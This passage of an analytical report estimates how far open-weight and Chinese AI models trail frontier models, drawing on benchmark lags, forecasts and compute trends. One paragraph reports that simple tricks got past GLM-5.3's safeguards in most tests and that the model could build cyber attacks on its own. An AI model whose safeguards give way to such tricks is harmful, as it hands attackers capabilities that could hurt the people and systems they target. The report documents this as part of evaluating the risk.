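However, the kind of work that agents do well may favour followers. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April 2026 that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Leaders need judgement to find out which ideas are worth pursuing, but followers often know that already and need engineers to make the ideas work. Today's agents may therefore supply more of the labour that followers lack, although they can't supply the chips for their experiments.

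### Can followers get the best agents?

If a follower had the leader's resources but used only its own agents, it would speed up at the same capability level as the leader did, so it would follow the same path a fixed number of months later. The lag in months shrinks only if the follower can use agents better than its own, and grows if the follower has too little compute to benefit from agents as much as the leader did.

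Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader finishes an agent that doubles the pace of research. If the follower can rent the agent immediately and gets the same speedup, it will reach the leader's current level in three months instead of six.

| Delay before the follower can use the agent | Lag at that level |
|---|---|
| None | 3 months |
| 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 5 months |
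| 6 months or more | 6 months |

The follower also needs enough compute. If the leader doubled its pace by doubling both labour and experiments, a follower that could double only its labour would work about 1.5 times as fast as before. Even with immediate access, it would take about four months.

Leaders sometimes hold back their best models. Redwood Research judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was well ahead of anything the public could use. The internal models don't fit the view that Mythos was a single jump after which progress continued at its old rate, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue this. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" on their agents than ordinary users do. The comparison is loose, and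 a company like Moonshot is far from an ordinary user, but leaders can certainly run many more copies of a model than a follower can.

Once a model is on sale, price is a smaller obstacle. In 2025, MiniMax was spending about $64 million a year on staff. The same sum would buy each employee about 45 million tokens a day at $10 per million tokens, or about nine million at $50. A follower could therefore give each employee a lot of AI help for much less than it spends on research compute.

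A follower may not need the most expensive model. Willison (2026) links to a Financial Times story from August which reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Many customers evidently found the cheaper tools good enough, and the same may be true for much of a follower's engineering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects competition from open models to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users.

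But followers that rent agents from a leader also help pay for its chips. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. According to Willison, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July. The 2025 revenues of MiniMax and Z.ai were tiny by comparison.

Restrictions on who can buy probably matter more than price. Chinese followers can't openly rent Anthropic's agents, because the company doesn't sell Claude in China. They can get some access through the grey market, but sending unreleased code and research plans through anonymous resellers is a serious risk. Followers in countries where Anthropic does sell Claude have easier access, though they still have to respect its terms.

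Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A follower can run Kimi K3 on its own chips without telling anyone what it is working on, and no one can cut off its access. But the agents then use scarce chips that the follower also needs for its experiments. Renting a model moves the agents' work to someone else's data centre. That is especially attractive to companies that can't legally buy the best chips, but the leaders often refuse to serve those companies.

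The evidence so far shows a leader gaining a lot from AI labour, but it doesn't show followers gaining less. METR had inside access to Anthropic, and METR's figure for all developers doesn't separate leaders from followers. Both groups need compute to use agents, but followers have far less of it. They would have to increase their compute spending about fourfold a year just to keep the gap with Anthropic from growing.

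## How far behind are the followers?

On November 4, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro performed as well as a closed model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Other 2026 estimates of the lag range from about five weeks to ten months. They differ so much because people use different tests, measure the lag from different starting points and look at different groups of followers.

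### How to measure a lag

Raschka's method is one of the simplest:

1. Choose a score that works for both old and new models. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.
2. Find the open model's score and the day its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.
3. Find the first publicly available closed model with at least that score. This was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September.
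4. Count the days between the two releases.

The result is a backward-looking lag, the age of the closed model that the best open model now matches. A forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed model. The best closed model on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and nobody can measure how long its lead will last until an open model matches it.

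A backward-looking lag can make a lead seem shorter than it was. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Kimi K3 fell short of its score in July, but K3.1 Pro passed it in November, so Fable 5 stayed ahead of open models for up to 148 days, or nearly five months (less if another open model passed it sooner). K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag was only two months, because Raschka's method counts only the newest closed model that the follower matches. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and by December 3 it had reached 93 days.

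Another method measures every gap that an open release closes. A gap runs from the date a closed model first reaches a certain score on a benchmark, such as 50%, to the date an open model does. In spring 2026, 17 benchmarks provided about 110 such gaps. This method needs fairly complete data, because a gap looks too long if nobody tested the first open model that could have closed it. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score.

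Two models rarely get the same score, so any estimate of the lag needs a rule for scores that nearly match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and so 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines through the best American and Chinese models gave a lag of 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single good or bad release, but they can hide a real change of pace.

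The same post estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% interval from 7 to 10.6 months. A trend through all the leading Chinese models gave a lag of 11 months. These forecasts are much less certain than a count of days between past releases.

### The estimates

The two most detailed government efforts are American and British. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, compares Chinese models with American ones in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like Epoch AI with its Capabilities Index, CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. It looks for the values that best fit this formula:

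chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking. It describes 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a decade of experience, and several simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step.

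Other estimates use different mixtures of tests:

- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, chose benchmarks of coding, web research and other work done by agents.
- Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks and averaged the results.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete.
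- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

| Date of estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best open models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 |
| Spring 2026 | best open models | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Spring 2026 | best open models | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | best open models since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
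| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | about 8 |
| June 2026 | best open models | Dborin's 18 benchmarks | just under 5 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | about 6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, hacking | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
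| August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Cloutier and colleagues, agent work | 4.8 and 6 |
| September 2026 | best open models | METR's tasks, fitted by Mozilla | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | best open models | Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6–7 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 5.7 |

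Most of these estimates lie between four and seven months. The shortest come from Artificial Analysis, and the longest from private benchmarks and CAISI.

### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI found that the gap in hacking has narrowed. In its internal tests, open models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found a steeper trend. They divide recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and conclude that open models took about half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first important closed model. The lag was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agentic era.

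That halving is based on just three eras, and it depends on which model starts each one. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 came out soon afterwards and did better on their tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. Their figure for the reasoning era also depends on the choice of tests. They found that DeepSeek needed its May 2025 update of R1 to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but on Raschka's index, the original R1 was level with a closed model only 130 days older.

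Dborin's results show how easily relying on one index can mislead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been falling since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. But across all 18 benchmarks, the average lag had barely changed. On December 3, the best open model was still 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

The 17-benchmark comparison found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since then on both public and private tests. There is good evidence of a shorter lag in hacking, but not overall, because the comparisons show three different trends.

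### One model, several lags

Kimi K3's results varied widely between tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. The same company's Progress Index put it 95 days behind, partly because Raschka counted from the day Moonshot published the weights, 11 days after announcing the model.

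In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of those benchmarks test vision or agent work, and that none test hacking or very long documents. K3 was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

The largest gap was in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and had to turn them into attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets the hacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 achieved it for none.

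K3 did better on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack. K3's overall hacking score also has a wide margin of error because the testers based it on a single benchmark.

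### Why do the estimates differ?

Developers can train their models on problems like those in a public benchmark, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in web data. This would explain why open models lag further behind on private tests, but only if followers do it more than leaders. They plausibly do, since leaders have more paying customers to please and less need for a good benchmark score to attract attention.

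DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
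|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

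This pattern could have causes other than training toward benchmarks. The mathematics tests are now so easy for all three models that they can't show much difference between them. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they are public. It may be worse at long, difficult tasks, where frontier models have improved fastest.

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, a claim that needs a similar correction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that the model was probably the best open one for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

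**Hosting.** The organisations that run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company's servers, so they often pay other companies to run the open model. Faulty software at those companies can make the model perform worse, which could exaggerate the lag on private tests. Hosting problems are unlikely to explain most of the lag, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it controlled, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores as a check, and still found an eight-month lag.

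Test settings can also affect scores. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to maximize open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Some private benchmarks may overstate closed models' abilities, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath and the ARC puzzles have passed through closed developers' servers.

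**Unreleased models.** Leaders often finish a model long before they sell it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 for selected partners and released Fable 5, which has about the same estimated capability score, on June 9. If we assume that K3.1 Pro matched all three when it passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, the lag depends heavily on when the clock starts:

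| Start of the clock | Lag until Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview | 8.3 months |
| Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 6.9 months |
| Anyone could buy Fable 5 | 4.9 months |

Public release dates are the right ones to compare when estimating when criminals will be able to download what companies can now buy, but judging which developer is ahead requires comparing when each finished its model. Moonshot must also have had K3.1 Pro for some time before it published the weights, so the true lag between the developers could be somewhat shorter than 8.3 months.

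Delays of this kind aren't new. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, whereas about 114 days passed between the likely end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If leaders now hold models back for less time than they used to, measurements based on release dates will make followers look slower, relative to the past, than they really are.

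The measured gap depends on the choice of tasks, even within hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on whole networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Distillation could contribute to such differences if it works better for short answers than for long projects.

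### Open models, Chinese models and nearby rivals

People often use the lag of open models to measure how far behind China is. This has been reasonable since mid-2024, because from then on the 17-benchmark comparison gives nearly the same results when it is limited to Chinese open models. Chinese companies also have closed models, but these weren't clearly better than the open ones in spring 2026. In the scores Epoch AI published that May, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6.

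The best American open model on December 3, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months more than K3.1 Pro. An American government agency that insisted on running a model itself and refused to use Chinese ones would therefore be about six months behind.

None of these comparisons shows how far the leader is ahead of its closest competitor, which is usually another large American company. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores to give the number of days each company took to release a model at a given level after the first company had done so. The last two figures for Moonshot use scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3.

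| Company | 150 points (first reached August 2025) | 153 points (November 2025) | 155 points (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | first | 23 days | first |
| Google | 103 days | first | 14 days |
| Anthropic | 182 days | 79 days | first |
| Meta | 244 days | 141 days | 62 days |
| Moonshot | 256 days | 240 days | 161 days |

The leader reached the first level 103 days before its nearest rival and the next level 23 days before. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the last level on the same day. Moonshot took five to eight months to catch up, but this open-model lag greatly overstates how long any one company was alone at the frontier.

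Small differences in the table mean little. Anthropic took 182 days to reach 150 points, but Opus 4.5 had already scored 149.9 after 109 days. Epoch AI's intervals (90% or similar) are also wide compared with the gaps between the companies. The interval for Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 152.4 to 163.1.

Meta is the most surprising follower. It fell far behind with Llama 4, but Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was only two months behind at the 155-point level. A company with enough money and chips can apparently recover quickly, at least if it also hires a new team.

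Mythos Preview may have given Anthropic a larger lead. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year with that model included and 18 without it, compared with 14 for OpenAI. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on the hacking challenges (70.5% to 65.6%) and almost as well on PortBench (78% to 80%), but much worse at turning flaws into working attacks (41% to 57%). Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore about two weeks for some skills and longer for others.

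### What is a month worth?

Frontier models are improving faster than they used to, so a lag of a given length now means a larger difference in ability. METR measures ability by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people, whom METR times on a set of tasks, mostly in software.

METR originally estimated that the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months. The newest estimate, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. If a follower is on the same path as the leader but some months behind, then:

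leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours, at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 6.9 | 4 hours |

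A follower four months behind the leader can now handle tasks less than half as long as the leader can, down from about two thirds as long. Mozilla puts the ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's at 1.74 for a lag of 4.4 months, assuming that closed models double their horizons every 5.5 months. At the newer rate, the ratio would be about 2.3.

A falling lag in months doesn't by itself show that followers are catching up in ability. A follower whose time horizon was always two thirds of the leader's would have been four months behind at the old rate but only two at the new one.

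Capability scores are also hard to compare across dates, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds new results. OpenAI's o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 table and only 2.7 below it in May 2026, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI estimated in October that three months corresponded to about 7 points, and in May that four months corresponded to 8. The rise from 7 to 8 points could easily come from the recalculation.

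Time horizons are a less natural measure for work whose quality is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmark figures also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates based on METR's data were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

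If benchmarks exaggerate leaders' and followers' horizons by the same factor, the ratios in the table are still right, but if followers tune their models to benchmarks more closely than leaders do, the real difference is larger than the ratios suggest. Cloutier and colleagues' experience fits the second case. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their agent tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

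For some purposes, though, what the follower can already do matters more than how far it trails the leader. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after the company had announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the tests. Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of a rival's open model, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

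A weaker model can also succeed by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. Open models are often cheap enough to make this practical. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short hacking tasks that both could reliably solve. Repeated attempts wouldn't help K3 with the Chrome flaws if it lacks the skill altogether. Against a real company, each failed attempt might also alert the defenders.

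## Has diffusion been faster than forecasters expected?

In late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China in AI, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Two years later, and seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched it on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. Followers have clearly caught up faster than those experts expected. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have been much more accurate, and the boldest of them overestimated how fast followers would catch up.

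### What people predicted

The best-known prediction about small teams came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked him whether an Indian start-up could build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4). According to DailyAI, Altman replied, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." He added that it was the start-ups' job to try anyway. According to fuller reports of the question, Anandan had in mind three engineers with $10 million.

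Nobody has built a frontier model with so little, so Altman was right about that case. DeepSeek was a much bigger effort, so its success with R1, four months after o1, counts only against the broader claim that small companies couldn't get close. According to Storyboard18, Altman made a similar distinction in February 2025, saying that staying at the frontier of pre-training was still expensive but that training reasoning models was "doable".

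In November 2024, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The gap looked likely to shrink if Meta also released Llama 4 openly. It did shrink, but Llama 4 was a disappointment and Chinese companies did most of the catching up. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put it at four in May 2026. Epoch AI didn't have its Capabilities Index in 2024, so part of the fall from twelve months to three may come from the change of measure.

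*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional leading American AI company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It places other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025, and DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. A month after its publication, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. It considered a lasting Chinese lead over the United States unlikely, though Chinese models might do better at times or in some fields.

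Some forecasts measure diffusion by the number of models rather than in months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the growth of the largest training run, about 4.6-fold a year, and uses past data to estimate how many other notable models will come close to that size. The middle scenario has about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, compared with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. A base model and the reasoning model built on it count as one.

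Two forecasts from 2026 differed on whether the lag would shrink. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected open models to stay six to nine months behind. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the shrinking lag on one index in a straight line to zero, though the title was partly a joke.

| Made | Prediction | What happened | Error |
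|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | China at least three years behind (experts cited by Chow) | V3 matched GPT-4o after seven months | Lag much too long |
| June 2023 | "Totally hopeless" for small teams to compete with OpenAI (Altman) | R1 followed o1 by four months, but no small team has taken the lead | Too pessimistic, if it covers teams like DeepSeek |
| November 2024 | Open models a year behind, perhaps less after Llama 4 (Epoch AI) | Three months in October 2025, four in May 2026 | Right direction, but for the wrong reason |
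| April 2025 | Other companies 3–9 months behind in late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Nearest rival one to three months behind, Moonshot about eight | Lag too long for the nearest rival |
| April 2025 | China about six months behind in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Four to eight months on most tests | About right |
| May 2025 | China unlikely to overtake for long (Recorded Future) | Still behind in December 2026 | Right so far |
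| May 2025 | About 30 models above 10^26 operations by January 2027 (Epoch AI) | No full count yet, but most Claude models of 2026 fell below | Probably too many |
| February 2026 | Open models 6–9 months behind (Lambert) | Four to seven months on most tests | Lag slightly too long |
| June 2026 | Lag reaches zero on December 3, 2026 (Dborin's straight line) | 93 days on that date, as Raschka measured it | Lag too short |
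| July 2026 | Moonshot matches Mythos Preview in late December 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, a similar model, on another index in early November | Lag possibly too long |

Ten predictions are too few for a proper test, and they aren't a random sample. People remember Altman's remark because it soon looked wrong.

### Which methods went wrong?

Most people who based their forecasts on compute mistakenly treated the difference in budgets as a difference in results, and so expected followers to fall further behind. Lambert admits he was one of them, and says many other experts also expected the leaders' huge budgets to widen their lead.

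Epoch AI's forecast of model counts probably also went wrong because frontier models needed less compute than the trend implied. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only two had estimates above 10^26. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were also below 10^26, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post notes that "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. Other companies may also train larger models than Anthropic, so the forecast could still turn out roughly right.

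*AI 2027* overestimated training compute by even more. In its scenario, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, at least ten times as many as most of the Claude models released a year later. But *AI 2027*'s forecast of China's lag was good. A lag depends on the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, so overestimating both by the same factor doesn't change the forecast.

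Assuming that the latest lag would roughly continue worked well as a forecast. It would have failed badly in late 2024, just before R1, and it can't predict a turning point. Extending the *trend* in the lag worked less well. Dborin's trend line would put open models ahead of closed ones from December 4, 2026, and further ahead every month after that. Copying can't produce such a lead, because once open models catch up, their developers have no better model to copy.

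The line also depended heavily on coding. Dborin found that the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but that it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. Judging by the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, people who saw R1 as the start of a steady trend towards parity were also extrapolating from an unusually good month for followers.

Forecasts based on expert judgement erred mostly by predicting lags that were too long, at least until 2025. Altman also had a commercial reason to discourage competitors. But judgement is hard to separate from the other methods, since *AI 2027* also drew on trends, war games and feedback from over 100 people. It was also written after R1, and a forecaster in April 2025 who knew that DeepSeek had followed OpenAI by four months needed much less foresight to predict a six-month lag.

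### Counting efficiency twice

Small-team efficiency is a reason to shorten a forecast lag only if the forecast left it out. The formula from earlier, which turned a compute gap into a lag, needs one more term to show this:

lag in months = 12 × ln(G ÷ s) ÷ ln(g)

G is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. The new term, s, is how much more the follower gets from each unit of compute than the leader does, whether through talent, careful engineering or copying.

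A forecaster who looks only at compute budgets implicitly sets s to one. In the earlier example of a tenfold gap, that gives a lag of about 15 months. If s is actually three, the lag is about eight months, so the forecast is about seven months too long.

Now suppose another forecaster has seen followers trail the leader by five months for two years, and predicts another five-month lag next year. That lag already reflects everything that made the followers quick, including their efficiency and their copying. Subtracting the same seven months would put them two months ahead, which makes no sense if much of their efficiency comes from copying the leader.

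A forecast that extrapolates from past lags needs correcting only if s changes. If better copying raised s from three to four, the lag would shrink by about two months. If a crackdown on distillation cut s from three to two, the lag would grow by nearly three months. Another small team coming close to the frontier is not evidence that s has changed, because small teams did so throughout the period on which the forecast is based.

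The same test applies to the real forecasts. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate came from observed lags, but its main example of a follower was Meta, a rich company with a large team. It included little about companies like DeepSeek, so R1 was a good reason to shorten it. *AI 2027* came out after R1. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up by the same authors at the AI Futures Project, says they were impressed by DeepSeek and assumes that companies constantly pick up each other's methods, so shortening the *AI 2027* forecast because of DeepSeek would count the same evidence twice.

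The follow-up also calculates China's lag from compute, and this calculation may need the correction. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It expects China to concentrate most of its share in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American project. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which the formula converts to a lag of roughly three to five months, close to the three to six months in the scenario.

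There is little sign of such a merger so far, since dozens of Chinese companies were still building competing models in November 2026. The AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's own share at barely 1% and OpenAI's at 5% to 10%. Without a merger, the formula gives a lag of 11 to 15 months. CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag at about eight months in May 2026, and most other estimates for Chinese models were shorter. For DeepSeek to be eight months behind, s would have to be about 1.5 to 3. The calculation is rough because the shares are old and cover more than training, but efficiency and copying seem to have produced some of the reduction in lag that the AI Futures Project expected from a merger.

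Epoch AI forecast the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, not how long other companies would take to match the leading models. If methods improve, a company can match an old 10^26 model with far fewer operations. Capabilities could then spread to dozens of companies while the number of models above the threshold hardly rose.

### What forecasters expect for 2027 and 2028

Few current forecasts expect followers to catch up by 2028. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays three to six months behind through that year. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese companies was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, but was less sure about later years. In May 2026, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicted that closed American models would clearly pull ahead. Ahmed (2026),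 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

The main reason to expect a shorter lag is that Cloutier and colleagues found it halved from one era to the next. If it halved again, open models would need only about two and a half months to match the next era's first important closed model. But they also found that each new era starts with a leader jumping ahead. A new kind of model in 2027 could therefore widen the gap at first, even if followers then closed it faster than in any earlier era.

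### Why the gap might widen

American companies are building data centres that Chinese companies can't yet match. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but American supply is growing fast. The computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of the year.

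Suppose a leader's training compute grew fourfold a year and a follower's grew 2.5-fold, with efficiency rising sixfold for both. The compute gap would widen 1.6-fold each year, while the follower gained 15-fold from compute and efficiency together (2.5 × 6). The lag would grow by 12 × ln(1.6) ÷ ln(15), or about two months, each year, which would be easy to see by the end of 2028. But people have made this argument before. Lambert was surprised that the leaders' extra compute hadn't already produced a growing margin, and Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. A steady lag through 2027, after the new data centres open, would be strong evidence that compute matters less than these forecasts assume.

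Export controls add to the problem for Chinese companies, making compute about 60% more expensive in China by the AI Futures Project's estimate. Ahmed also mentions immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Interconnects doubts that new rules on distillation would make much difference, since followers have other ways to keep up. A successful crackdown would help show how much copying has mattered. If Chinese models fell further behind within a few months of losing access to American ones, it must have mattered a lot.

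Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Followers can't rent or distil a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. The lag between public releases doesn't measure this lead, and might even shrink while the lead grows. Charts like Anthropic's, which date the unreleased models, help outsiders detect it. If AI-led research keeps speeding up the leaders, as METR found at Anthropic, the gap between internal and public models should grow first.

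Data may become harder to copy too. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects leaders to move from coding, where anyone can download huge amounts of public code, into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private. Leaders also have many more customers using their agents, and may be able to train on feedback from them. If this is right, followers should stay close in coding but fall behind in office work that needs expert knowledge.

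Chinese companies that publish their weights could also run short of money. Interconnects expects them to start having trouble raising funds, possibly as soon as late 2026, and expects the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later. DeepSeek's reported $7.5 billion in funding shows that at least one of them could still raise plenty in 2026. Smaller or later releases from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in 2027 would support the prediction.

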